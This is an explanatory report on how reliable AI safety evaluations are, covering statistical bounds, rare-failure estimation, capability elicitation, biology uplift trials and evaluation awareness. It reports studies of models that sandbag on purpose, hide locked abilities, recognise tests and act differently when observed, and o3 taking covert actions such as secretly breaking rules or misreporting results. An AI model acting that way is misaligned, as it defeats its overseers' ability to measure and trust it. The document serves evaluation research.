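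### How reassuring a clean capability test should be

The 3/*n* bound suits failures that happen at random across many uses. A dangerous-capability evaluation is usually meant to find out whether a model has an ability at all, and repeating a poor test a million times helps little. The evaluation's value depends on its sensitivity, which is the probability that it detects a real danger, and on how often it flags a safe model as dangerous.

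Bayes' rule combines a test's sensitivity and false alarm rate with what the developer believed beforehand. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. The test then passes 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. A developer who knows only that its model passed should therefore put the chance of danger at 40/760, or about 5%, down from 20% before the test. With a worse test, a pass would lower that chance by less.

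| Sensitivity | Dangerous models that pass, out of 200 | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 5% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 16% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 20% | 20% |

At a sensitivity of 0.1, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so its result leaves the chance of danger at 20%. Below 0.1, a clean result slightly raises that chance. This could happen if dangerous models recognised the test and hid their abilities while safe ones occasionally triggered it by accident.

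Running several weak tests can make up for their weakness if they miss different things. If a model passes ten tests that each have a sensitivity of 0.3 and make errors independently, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2%, though only 35% of safe models would pass all ten. If the ten tests instead miss the same things, so that any model that passes one passes them all, the chance stays at 16%.

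The starting estimate also matters. After a clean result on the test with a sensitivity of 0.8, someone who had put the chance of danger at 50% should still put it at 18%, while someone who started at 2% should now put it below 0.5%. Both can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Doctors can measure a blood test's sensitivity by trying it on patients they know have the disease. AI evaluators can't do this for a capability that no model has yet shown, so they have to estimate sensitivity from substitutes, such as models in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability. This estimate may be wrong, and the calculation above doesn't account for that.

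### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed how to make room for it. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

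Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the reader should put the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

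The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their main example is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. It put the risk of the machine producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere. The analysis treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but any observers would see surviving planets and stars around them, however dangerous the universe was. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed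 this flaw. Their corrected estimate put the risk even lower.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower an estimate that is already close to zero, because nearly any alternative will be higher. They agree that this uncertainty never goes away, since every argument might be flawed, but point out that a second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes is a good example. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that even if they didn't they probably could not lose their electric charge in the way the dangerous scenario required, and that even if they could, the long lives of certain stars ruled out rapid growth. Ord and colleagues add that even if there were a 90% chance that their own reasoning was wrong, the reader in the example should still raise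 the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The weak part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate for a collider. For an AI model, there is at least a natural starting point, the developer's estimate from before testing, because worthless tests would give no reason to change it. In the earlier example, that estimate was 20%. Suppose a large set of clean results would lower the chance of danger to 0.1% if the argument from tests to safety holds, and that there is a 10% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance of danger is then 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2.1%. Even if further tests of the same kind reduced the 0.1% to zero, the total would still be 2%. To get below that, the developer has to check the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart listed, or find evidence that does not depend on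 them.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The simplest of several ways researchers have found to get more out of each trial is stratified sampling: dividing conversations into groups, testing the risky groups more heavily, and weighting the results by each group's share of real use. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns biology, and the failure a developer fears can happen only there. A million clean tests drawn from those conversations put an upper limit on the failure rate of three in a million within the group, and three in a billion overall. The overall limit is a thousand times lower than a million clean tests drawn at random from all conversations would give. All of that gain comes from assuming that the failure can't happen in the other 999 of every thousand conversations.

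Importance sampling takes the idea further. Testers draw inputs from a distribution in which the failure is much more common, then scale each failure down by how much more likely they made it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of one), for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion samples, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

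On the four-layer model, the best method was typically off by a factor of about five, compared with about 14 for guessing the same number every time. That is real progress, but it somewhat overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer worried about an unseen catastrophe has no known probabilities with which to make that adjustment.

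Importance sampling also has to find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a second method that doesn't. For each sample, they split the model's internal state (the numbers that determine its output) into two parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, turning *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and it did worse than importance sampling in their tests.

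Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) without adjusting the estimates. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety test. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu added a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one case in ten reaches the first step, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six steps, the overall probability is one in a million, but testers only have to measure one-in-ten events. At each step, they keep the cases closest to failure and generate new ones near them.

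Splitting had less bias than the other methods, and it did as well or better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The choice of method therefore depends on how a developer weighs the risk of delaying a safe model against the risk of releasing a dangerous one.

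Rico Angell, Raghav Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to ordinary chat models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They first showed that testing one reply per request is too few. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced its single most likely reply to each. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. This kind of count is very sensitive to errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, it would mark about 63% of the requests that got only harmless replies as having received a harmful one.

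Angell and colleagues then altered the models' internal states to make them less safe, sampled from the altered versions, and converted the results back into estimates for the original models. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, so it cannot confirm estimates for events much rarer than one in 10,000. The computation required also remains a problem. In a comparison in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), one earlier method had to evaluate 128,000 outputs to produce a single estimate.

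Another approach is to extrapolate from the probability that each test query will produce a harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability even for queries that had not yet produced one. A count of refusals can't distinguish a hundred requests that each had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful output from a hundred that included some with a much higher chance. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, suggests how the highest probability among the queries should rise as their number grows. If *q* is that highest probability, −ln(−ln *q*) should rise by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries.

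For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds 0.06% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1.1% of the time. These rates have scores of about −2 and −1.5. At that rate, two more tenfold increases in the number of queries would raise the score to −0.5, so the worst of 100,000 queries should succeed about 19% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in each test set.

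Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, including sets of just 100 queries, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Most of these forecasts concerned the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which takes little computation to work out. A smaller experiment tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku would give useful instructions in any wording, and 75% of its forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

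A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding which risks to work on first, but large when deciding whether a catastrophe is likely. The method also depends on risk rising smoothly. If a model were dangerous only in response to one secret phrase, the ten worst queries in an ordinary test would show no sign of it. The largest set that Jones and colleagues forecast was at most a thousand times the size of the test. At that ratio, forecasting a billion real queries would take at least a million test queries.

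### When use differs from the test

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on inputs like those in the test. If a fraction *f* of real conversations are of a kind the test left out, the model might fail on all of them, and its failure rate in use could be as high as (1 − *f*) × 3/*n* + *f*. Increasing *n* reduces only the first term. If one conversation in 10,000 is of the untested kind, a billion conversations could contain 100,000 failures even after a clean test. Importance sampling and splitting do not reduce this number, because they only make it more efficient to estimate the failure rate on the kind of conversation that was tested.

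Attackers make matters worse by looking for whatever the testers missed. Angell and colleagues found that even innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real ones came from the same source. They hoped that past use would often be representative, but acknowledged that attackers adapt and that people put new models to new uses. Conventional software had the same problem in 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

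Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability. In principle, this would catch even a model that behaves well only on inputs that look like tests, since some inputs would look like real use. But estimates would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that random input could not meet it by chance. Developers can also draw test inputs from real use, as in deployment simulation, which reruns past user conversations using an unreleased model. This makes *f* smaller for familiar uses, but past conversations cannot include uses that only the new model's greater capabilities will make possible.

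A limited release provides the right kind of trials because the users are real. If a developer opens a model to a small group and monitoring finds no failure in ten million conversations, the failure rate for similar users is probably below three in ten million. The developer can then gradually let in more people and extend the bound to cover them. As with iterative deployment in general, this works only if the developer can notice and survive the failures. The bound also applies only to the kinds of people let in so far, which excludes attackers who are waiting for full access.

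## Experiments on what capability tests understate and overstate

The calculations in the last section depend on how accurate a test is. Researchers have tried to measure this by testing the same model in several ways or by comparing its scores with what people achieve when they use it. Some experiments found scores that were too low because the evaluators had not brought out everything the model could do. Others found scores that were too high, because a model that answers written questions well may still give little help to someone in a laboratory.

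### How much more a fixed model can do

The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators got a model to do in a test and what later users get it to do. The gap can be large even if nobody changes the model, because a score depends on the instructions, tools and time the evaluators gave the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test set-up unless it explains how the testers elicited that ability.

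Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much such choices matter. They surveyed five kinds of improvement that people can make to a finished model:

- giving it tools, such as a web browser or a calculator
- writing better prompts, for instance with worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step
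- building scaffolding, meaning software that splits a task into parts and passes them between copies of the model
- generating many answers and picking the best
- training the model further on better data.

Davidson and colleagues compared ways of improving a trained model by asking how much more computation the original training would have needed to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* would have needed *C′* to match its improved score, the gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, researchers trained a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore at least 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much computation as the original. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain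 of more than nine on many tests. It needed no extra training, but each answer took about ten times as much computation.

Most of the techniques gave gains above five, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about $50 million of computing to train, so 1% would be $500,000, and some techniques cost a hundredth of that. Many people who couldn't train such a model could therefore afford to improve one. The paper suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by adding protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

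These figures came from other researchers' papers, and many of the gains were narrow. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but not with planning. Evaluators have also adopted many of the techniques since 2023, including the web search that Anthropic's biology specialists used. The gap that matters now is between what competent evaluators can get a model to do and what later users will get it to do.

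Part of that gap comes from how long evaluators let a model work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens per task than usual. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its work so far and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers.

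| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
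| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large average gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The two software tests already had generous limits, which may explain why their scores rose so little. On the medical test, even 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

Letting models use more tokens helped a great deal in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues analysed 71 hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a whole network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million, so even tests this long had not found those models' limits.

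Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens. In mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones mostly kept improving. A developer that keeps the token limit fixed to make a fair comparison may therefore underestimate how much its new model has improved, even if the limit was adequate for the previous generation.

The extra attempts raise a different problem, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 without it. Whether an attacker would get such feedback depends on the harm. Someone breaking into a computer can usually see at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may not find out for weeks that it was wrong.

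Models also give up early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes runs in which a DeepSeek model tried to exploit software vulnerabilities in 21 tasks. When the model summarised its earlier work in one common way, it judged something impossible at some point in 76% to 86% of runs, depending on how often it summarised. With another method, it kept making progress late in the run and finished with better results at lower cost. Evaluators therefore should not rely on a model's judgement that a task is impossible.

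### Checking whether training finds a hidden ability

All these experiments show that scores rise when testers try harder, but not how close the best attempt came to the model's true limit, which nobody knew. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password. Evaluators can use such models to estimate how sensitive their methods are before relying on them.

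The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. In the tasks that required long answers, further training on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, provided the model trained on it many times. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

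The method worked less well when the examples were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the model it copied but often remained well below its own hidden ability, and adding more examples did not close the gap. They noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had relied on examples from an earlier Claude model.

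The researchers also tried training the model without examples, by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It often failed in mathematics because the locked model produced almost no correct answers to reward. If an ability exceeded any human's, nobody could write examples of it, so evaluators would have to rely on rewards. Those work only if the model sometimes succeeds and the evaluators can tell when it has.

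A password is also a simple lock, and in the main experiments it was added to a model that had already been trained. In a small experiment with toy models, abilities locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their locks resistant to training, which a developer trying to deceive an auditor might do.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three honest ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead a second team that had to work out which were which. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused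 all three honest models.

The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct example of a task was enough to bring out either sandbagger's full ability on it. But one sandbagger was holding back only on the hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time to train on those, so it still missed that model. Neither training on other tasks nor training the models to stop refusing requests exposed it. An evaluator who does not know which ability a model is hiding may therefore have to train it separately on every dangerous task.

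Training also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, in one case by 10 points, so a rise did not prove sandbagging. Training would have raised the missed sandbagger's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Training therefore seems to have done more than restore the ability that the password unlocked. The score after training is the right one for judging the risk from an attacker who can also train the model, but it may be too high for a model that the public can only use under supervision.

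Newer results are less encouraging about training. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to unlock two password-locked models with a small number of correct examples. After ordinary further training, the models averaged 28% and 18% accuracy, and the first model's results varied widely from run to run. With five worked examples in the prompt instead, they reached 58% and 51%. All the tests were multiple-choice, the format in which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples, so the two studies may contradict each other less than they seem to.

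Niyigaba and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity under honest and sandbagging instructions, switched off the components whose connections had weakened most, and trained only a few new parameters in their place. This method reached about 52% on both models, and its results varied much less between runs. No single method did best in all these studies. Each can only show a minimum level of capability, so evaluators should try several and rely on the highest score.

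### When a model keeps learning after the test

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before release, so until the next update, users get the version that evaluators tested. With continual learning, the weights would change as people use the model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, argued that ordinary use would then make test results out of date. It noted that leading models did not yet learn this way at scale.

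Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from users' corrections. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and after six months it knows more about exploiting them than it did when evaluators tested it. Other users object when it refuses their requests, and most of them have good reasons. The assistant learns that giving way usually pleases people, so it refuses less often. The original test results now understate its ability and overstate its caution, even though nobody attacked it or tried to make it more dangerous.

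A chatbot can remember a user's name just by looking up stored text, and the developer can delete any stored text that is harmful. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that a model has learned in its weights. A developer that kept the tested version could go back to it, but users would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

If the model is tested continuously, it might learn from the tests too, and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone has to test it again, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. None of these methods is ready. The statistical bounds in the last section would not help either, because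 a million conversations without a failure in one version of a model do not bound the failure rate of a different version.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A test can also overstate what a model lets people do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It remained unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work that they could not do without it.

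Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

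The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues chose in advance, as their main result, the number of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

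The models may still have helped. The interval is wide because only nine people finished, and at its upper end, models would have raised the success rate from about 7% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. Given the actual results, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results were slightly better for the models. In cell culture, the group with models succeeded more often (69%, compared with 55% of the other group) and finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. No other individual task showed a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group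 with models reached each step except one.

After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is a better summary than the main result alone because it uses more of the data, though it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. The language models most plausibly helped somewhat, but much less than their test scores had suggested.

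Some of the shortfall came from how people used the models. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows technique better than text does. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced they were missing out.

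In the DNA task, the models also often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were badly placed to notice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They concluded that wrong advice was common, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding people back. This makes the result less reassuring, because developers can fix wrong answers by releasing a better model, even if practical skill may remain hard to teach through a chat window.

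### Uplift on screen

People with models did much better when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little experience of complex biological experiments sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Its interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, which excludes 1, the value for no effect.

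On a virology test, people who could use models scored 0.28, compared with 0.05 for people who could not and 0.22 for experts. The experts could not use models either and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The exception was a long virology problem on which access to models made no clear difference, probably because finding the key scientific paper was a large part of the work and Zhang and colleagues had given that paper to everyone.

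The two trials used models of the same generation, so better models do not explain the difference. The results differed partly because someone taking a written test can submit the model's answer without understanding it. Models working alone often beat the people using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while people with models averaged 0.25 because they added their own errors or rejected good advice. Their average therefore understates what someone who had learned to use the models well could achieve.

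Earlier trials with weaker models had found little benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which language models made no significant difference to the viability of teams' attack plans. Later trials at Anthropic found notable uplift in planning, which contributed to its 2025 decision to strengthen the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Together, these studies suggest that models have become more useful for planning and problem-solving, but none of them measured laboratory work.

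### What a trial leaves out, and how fast it ages

Hong and colleagues studied beginners, so their trial provides little evidence of how much a model would help experts. An expert can recognise a bad suggestion, ask a better question and carry out the answer. Experts in a neighbouring field might benefit most, because the model would only have to supply the knowledge they lack. Anthropic's CB-2 scenario, in which a well-resourced team develops a novel weapon, concerns such experts.

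The trial also measured an average, but a single unusually able person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one beginner in 1,000 could use a model to do something that would otherwise be far beyond them. A random group of 77 would include such a person only about 7% of the time. Even if it did, one extra success would hardly change the group's average.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine the steps into a complete project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, as a real attacker might. The net effect is hard to judge. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak barrier. The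 trial gives this argument some support, because over half the participants without models learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be much harder for beginners.

The result also aged quickly. Most of the models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4 with version 4.5 and then 4.6. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice on the laboratory work, including the choice of DNA fragments, which many participants had got wrong. Better advice does not guarantee more successful experiments, so only another trial could show how much of the old result still holds. Such a trial takes most of a year to run and analyse, so it can provide little evidence about a new model before its release.

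Even an up-to-date trial would measure success at laboratory tasks, and someone would still have to estimate the risk of catastrophe from its results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. No experiment can safely check that estimate, which rests on the forecasters' judgement.

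### Which way the error is likely to run

For cyberattacks, scores are more likely to understate what a model can do than to overstate it. Both the test and a real attack take place on computers, success is easy to check, and attackers can run a model for as long as they can afford to. McFadyen and colleagues found that models were still improving at the largest budgets they tried. Scores could be too high if the practice targets were easier than real ones, for instance because they were undefended. But a developer should treat a low score on a short hacking test as the minimum the model can do.

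Written biology tests have been more likely to overstate than understate how much a model helps a beginner make a known kind of weapon, because they don't test whether the beginner can recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. This error is probably shrinking as models make fewer mistakes and people get better at using them. The laboratory trial now probably understates how much models help, because its participants used models that are more than a year old. A developer that used the trial's 2025 result to discount a 2026 model's high scores could therefore underestimate the danger.

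There is much less reason to discount a high score when the users are specialists, because they already have the skills that beginners lacked. A test that uses poor prompts or short runs may understate how much a model could help them. There is less evidence about specialists than about beginners, since none of these trials measured what trained biologists achieved with a model in a laboratory.

For harm that a model might do on its own initiative, tests that understate its abilities are a greater worry than tests that overstate them. No human user limits what the model can achieve, and evaluators may be unable to write examples of abilities that exceed their own. Tidy test problems can still overstate a model's abilities, but that error makes a developer too cautious, whereas a hidden ability could lead the developer to release a dangerous model. The experiments with password-locked models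 offer some reassurance, but a capable model might reason about the test and change its tactics, which a password lock cannot do.

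## Experiments on models that recognise tests or stop showing problems

Evaluators want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use. If it recognises that it is being tested, they measure only how it behaves under observation, which may be different.

Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests evaluation awareness, and they measure it in several ways that are easy to confuse. They may ask the model to tell tests from real use, check whether any reasoning it writes before answering mentions a possible test, or measure whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour makes a test misleading, because a model could recognise a test and report this but still act as it would for a real user.

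### Telling a test from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to identify the tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the benchmark.

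Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests, as 413 did. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out this ability, because using the same questions for every model could lower a score by as much as 0.08. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

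The models responded partly to writing style. All of them tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Replacing the last few replies with new ones from another model did not remove this effect. This is a problem for tests that replay real conversations, because traces of the earlier model remain in them.

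Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model with a score of 0.89 can still make mistakes. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real use, and it misclassifies one test in five. If its errors are independent, ten tests have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of catching it at least once. A model could instead behave well unless it rated the chance of being tested as very low. Tests would be less likely to catch it, but it would also have to behave well in much of its real use, which helps little if a single failure could be catastrophic.

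### Recognition that models do not mention

Evaluators usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, because they can read this reasoning without access to the model's internals. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The classifier could separate test prompts from real ones. It also correctly identified current safety tests, which suggests that the model already represents them as artificial.

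*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared this kind of internal signal with what six open-weight models wrote. In each model, the signal separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But an automated judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The classifier used to measure the signal may have relied partly on other differences between the test prompts and the real ones, such as topic and length, although Heidari and colleagues built it from matched pairs of prompts to try to prevent this.

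Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Mythos Preview. By reading the model's internal activity, it detected unmentioned awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports these figures in its policy paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026).

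Models can also behave differently in tests without mentioning a test in their reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of the main model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The difference in its use of type hints between tests and real use was still 7%, and in a smaller model it was 65%. Ordinary models may not work this way, since the researchers deliberately trained these models to behave differently in tests.

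Models can recognise a test without saying so, so low rates of stated awareness are only weak evidence that they have not recognised it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports extremely low rates of stated awareness when leading models were tested for cheating at tasks, but acknowledges that the models were probably sometimes aware without saying so.

### Changing what a model believes

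Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or misreporting results. Where o3 had reasoned about being in a test, they deleted that reasoning, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Where it had not, they inserted such reasoning, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

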